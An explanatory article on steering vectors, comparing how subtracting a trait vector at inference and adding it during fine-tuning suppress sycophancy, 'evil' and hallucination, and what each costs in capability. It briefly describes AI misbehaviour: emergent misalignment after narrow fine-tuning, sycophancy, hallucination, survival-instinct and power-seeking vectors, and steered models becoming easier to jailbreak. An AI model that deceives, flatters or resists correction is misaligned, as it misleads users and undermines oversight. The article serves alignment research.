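# Steering language models during training or at inference, and what each costs in capability

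## Steering vectors and the two times they can be applied

A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a language model's behavior when added to the model's internal state. Researchers have made such vectors for refusal, sentiment, and character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A vector for an unwanted trait can be applied at two different times to try to reduce that trait. In *inference-time steering*, an operator subtracts the vector from a finished model's internal state while the model writes its answers. In *preventative steering*, a developer adds the vector during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a new job, and removes it when the training ends.

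Suppressing a trait with a steering vector seems to harm a model's capabilities more at inference than during training. Runjin Chen and Arditi (2025) reported in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* that inference-time steering lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge, while preventative steering, which is applied during training, did not. They tested only one small model, and a knowledge test detects only one kind of damage, so the difference may not hold for other traits, models, tasks or measures of damage.

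### Activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, which it revises in a fixed series of steps called layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model used in many of these experiments, has 28 layers. The list after a given layer is the model's *activation* at that layer for that token. It encodes what the model has computed so far about the text, but people can't read it directly.

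Each layer reads this list, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes this process in detail, calls the running total the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the token's starting list plus everything the earlier layers have added. It may have hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

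Steering works because the layers communicate by adding to the stream. Someone outside the model can add to it too, and the remaining layers will process the addition along with everything else. This is useful only if the trait corresponds, at least roughly, to a *direction*, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers in the list. Interpretability researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds support for a weak version, in which some concepts work this way, and substantial evidence against the strong version, in which all of them do. Steering needs only the weak version. A vector that reliably changes a behavior has some causal influence on it, but it may capture only part of how the model represents the trait, or change several other things at the same time.

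### Building a trait vector

A *trait vector* is a steering vector for a character trait, computed as the difference between two averages. Many papers call it a persona vector, after the 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Arditi and three co-authors that introduced the method.

The pipeline starts from a written description of the trait, which a language model turns into pairs of contrasting instructions. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), every pair is then applied to every question, so P pairs and Q questions give P × Q comparisons. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, followed this pipeline for a trait they call "evil". Their model answered each question once as an evil assistant, with one of five more detailed instructions attached, and once as a plain helpful assistant. A second model, the judge, rated both answers for evil from 0 to 100. Grant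 and colleagues kept a pair of answers only if the evil one scored at least 50 and the helpful one below 50, which removes cases where an instruction did not produce the intended kind of answer.

They then recorded the model's activations on the surviving answers, averaged them over the tokens of each answer (leaving out the prompt), averaged again over the answers in each group, and subtracted:

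v = (mean activation on trait responses) − (mean activation on opposite responses)

The second group is only loosely the "opposite" of the first, since it contains ordinary helpful answers rather than exceptionally virtuous ones. The subtraction gives one vector for each layer, and the experimenter chooses which layer or layers to steer. None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what each layer computes.

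Suppose, to make the arithmetic visible, that activations had only two numbers. Two sycophantic answers have average activations of (3, 1) and (5, 3), so the trait mean is (4, 2). Two ordinary answers have (1, 2) and (1, 0), with a mean of (1, 1). The sycophancy vector is then

v = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1)

Now the model is partway through a new answer, and its activation is h = (2, 5). Subtracting v gives (−1, 4), and adding v gives (5, 6). Multiplying v by a *coefficient* α between 0 and 1 makes the change smaller. With α = 0.5, subtraction gives (0.5, 4.5).

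We can measure how far an activation leans toward the trait by multiplying each of its numbers by the corresponding number in v and adding the products. Here that gives 2×3 + 5×1 = 11 before steering, 1 after subtracting the full vector and 21 after adding it. Any other activation would also shift by 10, so an answer with no trace of sycophancy gets the same push as a fawning one. Steering also changes the activation's second number from 5 to 4 or 6. If that number carries information about something else, such as a date, steering changes that too. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance what other information a given vector will alter.

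Coefficients from different papers are rarely directly comparable. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, steer at a single layer, while Runjin Chen and Arditi steer at every layer. Some methods, including the standard one that *Angular Steering* (2025) describes, first rescale the vector to length one, while Grant and colleagues leave it at its natural length. A coefficient of 2 can therefore steer strongly in one experiment and weakly in another, though 0 always means no steering.

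### The two procedures

Inference-time steering takes a finished model and leaves its weights alone.

1. The operator chooses a trait vector, a layer and a coefficient.
2. The model begins to answer a prompt. At the chosen layer, software replaces the activation h with h − αv.
3. The remaining layers work from the altered activation and produce the next token.
4. The same subtraction happens for the next token, and for every token of every answer the operator wants to steer.

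Preventative steering addresses a different problem. Fine-tuning can teach a model more than the developer intended. The most striking case is *emergent misalignment*, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original finding, in which models trained to write code with hidden security holes suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions. Runjin Chen and Arditi describe a milder version of the same problem. A model trained on facts it did not know may learn those facts, or it may learn a broader habit of stating things it is unsure of, which later leads it to hallucinate.

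The developer wants the narrow lesson without the broad one. With preventative steering, training goes like this:

1. The developer computes the trait vector from the model as it stands before fine-tuning, and chooses a layer and a coefficient.
2. The model processes a training example. At the chosen layer, software replaces h with h + αv.
3. The training program computes the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model, in this steered state, predicted the text of the example.
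4. The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, changes them slightly so as to lower the loss. The vector itself stays fixed.
5. After many rounds of this, the developer removes v for good. The finished model runs on its plain activations, with nothing added or subtracted.

Grant and colleagues carry out the fourth step with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. One of their runs on 4,681 examples of evil answers takes about 15 minutes on a single high-end graphics chip.

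The two procedures use the same vector with opposite signs. To keep a model from becoming evil, a developer can either subtract the "evil" vector at inference or add it throughout training, which pushes the model toward evil while it learns. The rationale for adding it is that if the vector already supplies the trait during training, the optimizer doesn't need to encode the trait in the weights, so the trait should disappear when the vector is removed.

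### What each use requires

Anyone who runs a model and can reach its activations can steer it at inference. This requires a vector, which usually takes less data to make than fine-tuning does, and a few extra additions per token, which take almost no compute. The main practical advantage is that the operator can change the coefficient for each request, or set it to zero. *Angular Steering* mentions conditional methods that apply the edit selectively. If a trait turns out to be a problem months after release, the operator can build a vector for it then. The drawback is that the vector has to be subtracted every time the model runs, and anyone who obtains the weights can leave that step out.

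Preventative steering has nearly the opposite advantages and drawbacks. The finished model needs no special software, and anyone who downloads it gets whatever protection the training gave. But the developer must control the training run, and must fine-tune the model again if the coefficient proves too weak or too strong. This suits the companies that Kaczér and colleagues have in mind, which let customers fine-tune a model on their own data through a web service but control the training procedure themselves.

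The harder requirement is that the developer must guess which trait the data will teach before the model learns it. A wrong guess helps little. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, a sycophancy vector barely protected a model against learning the evil trait. Barez and colleagues explain that a developer can inform the guess by measuring how strongly the training examples project onto a trait vector before any fine-tuning, then flagging datasets or single examples that are likely to induce the trait. This works only for traits for which someone has already built a vector.

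### What counts as a cost

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes between efficacy (whether steering changes the property it targets) and specificity (whether it changes *only* that property).

The usual measure of efficacy is a *trait score*. In Runjin Chen and Arditi's version, the model answers 20 questions designed to bring out the trait, ten times each, and a judge model rates each of the 200 answers from 0 to 100. Grant and colleagues do the same, and caution that the absolute scores depend on the judge model. A score is therefore best compared with others from the same judge.

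The costs are failures of specificity, and they come in several kinds that are easy to run together.

*General capability cost* is the loss of skills the model had before steering. Researchers usually measure it with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. A model trained with preventative steering should be compared with one fine-tuned the same way at a steering coefficient of 0, because fine-tuning alone can lower the score.

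*Task-learning cost* is the intended knowledge or skill from fine-tuning that a model fails to learn or to show. Runjin Chen and Arditi measure it by teaching a model 1,000 facts that postdate its original training data, then asking about them in new wording. If an operator subtracts a vector from a fine-tuned model and the new facts vanish from its answers, they may still be in the weights. In that case, they will return when the steering stops, along with the trait the vector suppressed. If a vector added during training kept the model from learning the facts, stopping the steering won't recover them.

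*Coherence* is a judge model's rating of whether an answer is well formed and fits the question. Its main use is to detect when steering has reduced a model's answers to nonsense. Such answers get an excellent score for not being evil, so the problem shows up only in the coherence rating.

A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another because they test different things. If preventative steering were so strong that the model learned nothing from fine-tuning, its trait score would stay low, its answers would stay fluent and its MMLU result wouldn't change, since MMLU covers what the model already knew. Only a test of the new material would show that the fine-tuning had failed. A model could also learn all 1,000 new facts but lose some of its algebra. Coherence can stay high while answers become wrong, because a false answer can still be fluent and relevant. Kaczér and colleagues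 compared several training-time defenses and found that mixing randomly chosen harmless examples into the data let models learn their tasks well but made their answers less coherent.

All of these losses in capability also depend on the coefficient. Almost any steering method looks harmless at a low enough coefficient, but it also does little to the trait. A claim that one method preserves capability better than another is therefore most informative under *matched suppression*, where the experimenter first finds the coefficient at which each method lowers the trait score to the same level, then compares the capability lost.

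## Tests that use one trait vector both ways

The claim that preventative steering spares a model's capabilities goes back to the 2025 paper that introduced persona vectors. According to Runjin Chen and Arditi's later summary, adding trait vectors while fine-tuning on data that would normally produce bad behavior suppressed the behavior and largely preserved MMLU scores. In their follow-up that September, written in a fellowship program run by Anthropic, they taught one model a set of new facts and used the same hallucination vector to steer it either during training or at inference.

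### Teaching a model 1,000 new facts

New facts make a demanding test because learning them is hard to separate from learning to guess. Before training, the model would not have produced either a true fact it had never seen or a made-up statement. Runjin Chen and Arditi wanted to know whether the hallucination vector could keep the model from learning to guess without also keeping it from learning the facts.

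Runjin Chen and Arditi had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 facts from after December 2023, too recent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to have learned in its original training. Claude then turned each fact into 20 differently worded question-and-answer conversations, 20,000 in all. They fine-tuned Qwen on these conversations without steering, and again with the hallucination vector added at a range of coefficients. To test inference-time steering, they took the model fine-tuned without steering and subtracted the vector as it answered questions. In both cases they steered at every layer.

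They measured the hallucination score, accuracy on the new facts, and accuracy on MMLU's validation questions. To measure accuracy on the new facts, they asked one newly worded question per fact, and a judge model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) decided whether the answer matched.

Before fine-tuning, the model got about 6% of the new facts right, because some later events can be guessed from earlier ones. After ordinary fine-tuning it got 93%. Both kinds of steering could bring the hallucination score back to its baseline of about 20, so the two can be compared at matched suppression:

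| Model | Coefficient | Is the vector applied during the test? | New-fact accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | no | about 6% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | no | 93% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then inference-time steering | 2.0 | yes | 37% | 36% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | no | 79% | 84% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 93 − 6 = 87 points. Inference-time steering kept 37 − 6 = 31 of those points, or 36%, and preventative steering kept 79 − 6 = 73, or 84%. The 42-point accuracy gap between the two methods is far too large to come from the choice of questions, because the standard error of the difference is about 2 points with 1,000 questions. A second training run might give somewhat different numbers, and Runjin Chen and Arditi don't say whether they did one.

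At 79%, the model trained with preventative steering can state about 140 fewer facts than the roughly 930 that the ordinary fine-tuned model could, a loss of one in seven. The paper describes the method's side effects as minor, but this one could easily make it unattractive to a company fine-tuning a model on its own product manual, unless hallucinations were a bigger problem for the company.

The paper plots its MMLU scores but quotes none of them in the text. According to the text, inference-time steering caused a substantial loss of accuracy, while preventative steering "fully preserves" it at every coefficient tested. The graph's caption has the weaker "largely preserving".

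### Steering when the training data is harmless

Developers often don't know whether a dataset will teach an unwanted trait, so they may want to steer as a precaution. Runjin Chen and Arditi therefore also tried preventative steering on data with nothing wrong with it, again using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and steering at every layer.

The experiment used three sets of medical training data: mistaken advice, which induces bad traits; correct answers; and answers the model had generated itself. The last set is the cleanest control because training a model on its own output gives it almost nothing new to learn. If the model changes anyway, the steering is the likely cause.

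Without steering, training on either harmless dataset did not increase evil, sycophancy or hallucination. With preventative steering, the evil score stayed at zero and MMLU accuracy barely changed, but the sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their ordinary nonzero levels to about zero. Preventative steering therefore changed the model's behavior even though the training data was not making it worse.

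A model can get a hallucination score near zero by admitting ignorance when it doesn't know the answer, which would be an improvement with no loss of capability, or by declining questions it could have answered. Runjin Chen and Arditi's tests on harmless data don't distinguish between the two. MMLU is of limited help because it supplies four possible answers to every question, so a model too cautious to answer an open question may still choose the right option. The researchers limit their conclusion to harm "as measured by MMLU".

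Runjin Chen gave figures for a related experiment in an online comment. The training data was again correct medical advice, and the vector was "evil" at a coefficient of 3.0, which was strong enough to eliminate evil entirely when the training data contained the mistaken advice. The steered model scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 72.4 for the original model and 68.8 for the same fine-tuning without steering. The rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% in the original model to 4% in both fine-tuned models, so the steered model didn't keep its MMLU score by failing to learn from the data.

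Fine-tuning lowered the model's knowledge score by 3.6 points here. I would be cautious about concluding that steering protects against this kind of loss, if only because Runjin Chen called the experiments preliminary.

The 3.5-point gap between the two fine-tuned models comes from a single comparison and could shrink if the test were repeated. It is safer to conclude that a strong "evil" vector did no visible harm to performance on MMLU or the medical task. This test is also easier than the one with new facts, because evil has little to do with knowledge, whereas a hallucination vector concerns how readily a model states what it knows.

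### Comparing a steered model with an unsteered one

The third column of the table shows that the fact-learning experiment tested the two models under unequal conditions. The inference-steered model answered with the vector being subtracted from its activations at all 28 layers, while the preventatively trained model answered without steering.

This is the right comparison for an operator deciding what to deploy, since users have to accept any loss in capability while inference-time steering is on. But it is a poor guide to what each method does to the model's knowledge. Switching inference-time steering off restores the ordinary fine-tuned model and recovers the 56 points. Preventative steering loses only 14 points, but they can't be recovered this way because the steering was applied during training.

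Some of those 14 points might be hidden as well. The model learned its facts with the vector in place, so it may have learned some of them in a form it can use only with the vector present. Testing the trained model with the vector added would help settle this, but Runjin Chen and Arditi don't report such a test. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Tiejin Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) found that putting a vector back after training removed the gains from training. Their vectors were aimed at correct answers, so a trait vector could well behave differently.

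Subtracting a vector can hide a fact that the model has learned. One likely way it does this is by making the model say that it doesn't know. The instructions used to create the hallucination vector, which appear in *Steering at the Source* (2026), contrast inventing an answer with admitting ignorance. Subtracting the vector therefore pushes the model toward admitting ignorance, and does so equally whether or not the model has the answer.

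An experiment with a different vector shows how strong this effect can be. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a direction from the difference between questions that have an answer and questions that don't. When they added this direction and asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 100 trivia questions it had previously answered, it abstained on all 100. With a random vector of the same size, it abstained on 6. They didn't check whether the original answers were correct, so the experiment doesn't directly measure hidden knowledge. But the weights didn't change, so whatever the model had used to answer the first time was still there.

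If something similar happened in the fact-learning experiment, the fall to 37% looks less alarming. The judge recorded only whether an answer matched the fact, so it counted "I don't know" as a failure, just like a wrong date. Declining 560 questions makes a model less useful, but answering them wrongly is hallucination by any ordinary definition, even if the model's score on the 20 hallucination questions looks fine. Sorting the answers into correct, wrong and declined would show which of these happened. It would also help with preventative steering, where the missing facts could also be a mixture of errors and abstentions.

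The random vector in Lim and colleagues' experiment suggests another useful control, which is to subtract a random vector of the same size from the fine-tuned model. If the model still got about 93% of the new facts right, the loss would come from the hallucination direction in particular. If accuracy fell to 37% anyway, the disturbance itself would be the cause, and a smaller or better-placed one might avoid much of the damage.

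The MMLU loss is similarly ambiguous because Runjin Chen and Arditi don't specify how they scored the answers. If the model wrote its answers freely, some of the lost points could be refusals to choose an option. If the test compared the probabilities of the four options, the model couldn't refuse, and a lower score would mean that steering had interfered with finding the answer.

Steering only some requests would avoid part of the loss in capability. It helps less with the new facts, because factual questions are both the requests most likely to produce a hallucination and the ones for which the user wants those facts.

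### One small model

A model with more than Qwen's 7 billion parameters might represent factual knowledge and readiness to guess more separately, so subtracting the hallucination vector would hide fewer facts. It might also represent them less separately, so subtraction would hide more. The results show that a large gap between the two methods can occur, but they give no reason to expect the same 36% and 84% in another model.

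Later researchers have tested preventative steering much more widely than they have compared it with inference-time steering. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, used it in nine setups covering five model families, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. They didn't test inference-time steering, so their work is evidence about whether preventative steering is useful in general, but not about the size of the gap between the two methods. Tang and colleagues ran both methods on three models, but they applied inference-time steering to models that hadn't been fine-tuned, so they couldn't compare the methods at equal trait scores.

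### One benchmark for general capability

MMLU is entirely multiple-choice, so a model could become worse at recalling facts unaided, writing working code or following a long argument while its score fell only slightly.

Learning new facts can damage a model's recall of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't, then tested them on other facts they had known from the start. In a small Qwen model, accuracy on these old facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new ones. Accuracy didn't fall when the training included only facts the model already knew. The larger models they tried, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, followed the same pattern.

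Runjin Chen and Arditi asked open questions about the new facts but tested older knowledge only with MMLU, so their three measures could miss this kind of damage. A flat MMLU score is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the preventatively steered model kept its old knowledge.

Kaplan and colleagues also explain the errors caused by new facts differently, attributing most of them to interference between facts that the model represents in similar ways. When they taught a model about invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", it began to make mistakes about real cities. When they replaced the names with random identifiers, there was almost no such damage, even with a million new facts. If the model had learned a general habit of guessing, the choice of names wouldn't obviously matter.

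This doesn't refute Runjin Chen and Arditi, partly because the two groups mean different things by "hallucination". Kaplan and colleagues count wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right, while the hallucination score rates how freely a model makes things up on 20 chosen questions. Fine-tuning could cause both problems. But if interference causes many of the wrong answers, adding a hallucination vector during training may leave them in place even if the hallucination score returns to baseline.

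Kaplan and colleagues also reduced forgetting during fine-tuning by penalizing the model for drifting from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, a technique called self-distillation. This cut the loss on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts to within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't measure a hallucination trait score, so the result doesn't show that self-distillation works better than preventative steering. It does suggest that fine-tuning on facts can be made safer without losing 14 points of new knowledge.

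### Steering at every layer

The choice to steer at every layer may matter most, because it probably doesn't affect the two methods equally. Changes to the residual stream carry over from layer to layer, so repeated subtractions can add up to a much larger change than a single subtraction, unless the experimenter scales each one down.

In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at inference toward particular answers to yes-or-no questions about behavioral traits. For one trait, the model gave the intended answer a probability of 82% without steering. Steering at the layer with the largest average effect raised this to 89%, but steering at the three layers with the largest average effects, each at full strength, lowered it to 74%, worse than not steering. Steering every layer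 at full strength severely damaged the Llama model but barely affected a second model, Aya. Nelwan and Wicaksono attribute this difference to the particular models and how they set the steering strength, so it isn't a general rule about steering every layer.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a similar result for plain steering vectors on a small Gemma model. Steering four layers instead of one barely increased the intended effect, but it raised perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the generated text is, from 1.31 to 6.37. If the extra layers also did mostly damage in the fact-learning experiment, subtracting the vector at one or two well-chosen layers might have suppressed hallucination equally well and hidden fewer facts. *Steering at the Source* describes a more selective method that steers only a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, with much less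 loss of coherence.

Using fewer layers may have the opposite effect in preventative steering. Grant and colleagues applied a hallucination vector at a single layer while training the same Qwen model on data full of hallucinations, and the trait score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. Their data was written to teach the trait, which makes it harder to defend against than a list of true facts. Still, the result suggests preventative steering may need many layers to work against hallucination.

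Runjin Chen and Arditi applied both methods at the same layers, which keeps the comparison simple. But this choice may have given preventative steering the setting it needs and inference-time steering one of its most destructive settings. The 42-point gap is therefore a fair comparison of the two methods when both steer at every layer, but it may well overstate the gap between the best available version of each. To measure that gap, an experimenter would have to choose the layers separately for each method, adjust both methods until they reached the same hallucination score, and then count the facts.

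## What steering costs when the model is left unchanged

In the fact-learning experiment, subtracting a hallucination vector at all 28 layers left Qwen able to state only 37% of its new facts. That experiment used one vector, one small model and a rather aggressive form of steering. Other researchers have varied how strong inference-time steering is, where it is applied in the model and how the vector is made. They found capability losses ranging from nothing measurable to complete incoherence, so steering doesn't always cause a large loss. But steering strong enough to change behavior a lot usually damages something, and the damage often doesn't show up in MMLU scores.

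### How a vector does damage

Plain steering pushes every token equally, whether or not the trait is present. Some methods avoid this by checking each activation first and steering only those that seem to need it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a case where this check failed in Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model. One method corrected only the tokens that fell on the dishonest side of a boundary, but neutral text fell on that side too. The method therefore corrected text that didn't need it, and MMLU accuracy dropped by 16 points at the method's chosen strength. With a compassion vector, the same method did little harm. A second method stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered model at every strength tested.

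Strong steering can also push activations out of their normal range. Training tunes each layer to handle the activations that earlier layers usually produce, but it doesn't control what a layer does with very different ones. *Steering at the Source* contains some evidence for this. Adding a trait vector to an ordinary assistant made its answers incoherent at lower strengths than subtracting the vector did, and coherence fell more steeply. The researchers' explanation is that subtraction moves the model toward its usual way of writing, while addition moves it toward text it would almost never produce. Subtraction also reduced coherence once it went further than needed to suppress the trait.

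Part of the damage comes through the attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a *query* for the current token and compares it with a *key* for each earlier token. A better match gives a higher score, and the head converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%. If two earlier tokens score 2 and 0, their weights are 88% and 12%.

Adding a steering vector to an attention head's query changes each token's score by an amount that depends on how well the vector matches that token's key. Suppose two tokens score 2 and 0, which gives them attention weights of about 88% and 12%. If steering raises both scores by 1, the weights stay the same, because only the difference between the scores matters. If it lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 1, both tokens score 1, and the head takes half its information from each.

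Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, measured this effect on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and reasoning. With about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering moved attention away from these tokens, and stronger steering moved more of it. Blocking all such movement protected the model's abilities but removed most of the steering effect. The researchers therefore removed only the part of the steering vector that shifted attention from the important tokens to the unimportant ones. This cut the loss of capability by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

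Luo and colleagues steered the queries directly, but a vector added to the residual stream also changes the keys and everything else a layer computes. Misdirected attention therefore probably explains only some of the harm caused by trait vectors.

A vector can also eliminate the behavior it targets but suppress a useful one along with it. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) examines what happens when a user challenges a model's answer. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a vector for standing firm cut the rate of abandoning right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the rate of correcting wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. The gains and losses cancelled out, so accuracy didn't change. Removing the part of the vector that overlapped with a direction for wrong answers led to the same trade-off. These directions seem to control how readily the model changes its answer, regardless of whether the answer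 is right.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) suggests one reason for these side effects of steering vectors. A vector added to the residual stream reaches many attention heads. In the refusal vectors the paper studied, representing a concept well in some heads seemed to force its opposite into others. This could happen if the model stores more concepts than it has separate directions for, so some must overlap.

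### Stronger steering costs more

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Its test suite, SteerScope, has 15 metrics. One measures efficacy, meaning how clearly an answer expresses a chosen concept. Eleven measure side effects, such as changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The other three measure how well a method works in other languages and how much it depends on its training data.

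Stronger steering generally increased both efficacy and side effects. Any activation method that expressed the concept more clearly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall. That result depends on how much each side effect counts, so the researchers tried a million random weightings. In over 99% of them, no other method beat prompting on both efficacy and side effects. The figure was about 90% when a few metrics dominated the score.

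The table gives some of the results for English prompts, with each method at the strength that gave it the best overall score. All three measures run from 0 to 2. "Difference of means" is the method used to compute trait vectors. A-PSR, one of the strongest activation methods, learns its directions by training, steers at every layer and adjusts the steering strength from token to token.

| Model | Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
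|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2 2B | A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2 9B | A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

On the smaller model, the simple recipe had about a third of prompting's effect and reduced fluency nearly twenty times as much. Its loss of fluency on that model averaged 0.58 in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, more than double the English figure.

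Yang and colleagues plot accuracy on MMLU and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but don't list the scores. Across all eleven side effects, A-PSR worsened the metrics by an average of 11% of their range on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one. Surprisingly, some weak steering raised MMLU accuracy on the smaller model. Reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the change came from the vector's direction and not just from disturbing the model.

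These figures probably overstate how much suppressing a trait degrades a model's answers. The task in SteerScope is to work an arbitrary concept into an answer, even when it has nothing to do with the question. That tends to make answers less relevant whatever the method, whereas removing flattery need not. Yang and colleagues also applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which is late in the smaller model and about halfway through the larger one, and the simple vectors might have worked better at another layer.

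In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) looked for the strongest steering possible within a set limit on lost accuracy. Raj tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, and steered each behavior both up and down, for a total of 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the layer where steering affected the behavior most, then the strength that changed the behavior most while keeping accuracy on three multiple-choice tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of the unsteered model's. Raj then tested the same settings on new questions.

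| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases where some steering qualified | Cases that passed on new questions | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

A setting passed if it changed the behavior in the intended direction and kept the loss within the limit on all three tests. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behavior as intended on new questions, but only 9 kept the loss within the limit.

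The 1-point test is so strict that a setting can fail it even if steering does no harm. Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit, and two of the tests had only 1,500 questions. Suppose that steering changed 5% of the answers on one of those tests, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss would be zero, but the interval would reach down to about −1.1 points, and the setting would fail. Raj also notes that statistical uncertainty may explain some of the failures. The 3-point results are easier to interpret, and they show that most of these behaviors can shift measurably while scores fall by no more than 3 points on each of the three tests.

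Raj also measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, using the settings chosen under the 3-point limit. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts worse, rose by 6.6% on average. The increase tended to be greater when the added vector was larger relative to the activation it changed (rank correlation 0.82).

### Where the loss is small

Reports of steering with almost no loss of capability go back at least to 2024. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained each steering vector so that adding it made answers that showed a behavior more likely, and subtracting it made the opposite answers more likely. They steered Llama-2-7b-chat at one layer with four such vectors, for power-seeking, wealth-seeking, survival instinct and a willingness to become less helpful and honest. The model's MMLU accuracy was 45.9% without steering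 and between 45.4% and 46.0% with it.

This result is real but narrow in scope. The researchers chose these four behaviors because they presumed they were unrelated to knowledge. They also made a hallucination vector, but it isn't among the four. They ran MMLU only at coefficients of −1 and 1, although some of their examples of steered text use 2.

The choice of vector matters even at a fixed layer. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of vector, each at one strength chosen in advance. Vectors made from average differences often left the Llama models' scores on four general tests almost unchanged. Vectors made from the main axes of variation in the activations caused larger and more consistent losses. The data used to make the vector also matters. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), at the highest strength tested, one vector produced the intended behavior every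 time and never degenerate text. Another, made from a different selection of data, produced the behavior 92% of the time and degenerate text 21% of the time.

Goyal and Daumé tested for more specific kinds of damage in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. One of their tasks was to reduce overrefusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests because they sound dangerous. All the steering methods they tried reduced it without harming general abilities, and the models still refused plainly harmful requests. But the steered models also became much easier to jailbreak, which an operator who checked only fluency, MMLU and a list of harmful requests would have missed. Preventative steering can also change refusals, so it doesn't avoid this kind of problem either.

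Steering a smaller part of the model can reduce the loss further. In *Steering at the Source*, much of the persona vectors' effect comes from three attention heads in a single layer, in both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Llama model of similar size. Switching off the heads that contributed most sharply reduced the traits in Qwen, while coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed stable. The researchers then compared steering just the three heads with steering elsewhere, scoring each location by how far it could suppress a trait while coherence stayed at 80 or above. The best possible score was 100. For a humorous persona in Llama, steering the three heads scored 100, while steering the residual stream at the end of the layer scored 40.7.

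Most of that improvement didn't require finding the heads, however. Steering the residual stream halfway through the layer, just after the attention heads had added their output, scored 94. Steering the heads still worked best for every trait the researchers suppressed in Llama and for nearly all of them in Qwen. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also reports that steering attention worked better against sycophancy than steering the residual stream. Larger models may not have such a convenient target, since the two bigger models that *Steering at the Source* examined had these heads in several layers.

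Hallucination was the hardest trait to suppress in Qwen. The three heads scored 73 on it, compared with 85 or more on each of the other five traits. When the researchers tested MMLU while steering the residual stream at a single layer, accuracy stayed within 0.5% of normal for every trait except hallucination. The large losses in the fact-learning experiment, which steered against hallucination, may therefore reflect that trait as much as inference-time steering in general.

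*Activation capping* limits the push instead of moving it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduces the method with a vector that points from other characters toward the model's default assistant persona. The method steers only when an activation h falls too low along this direction v, and then adds only what is missing:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

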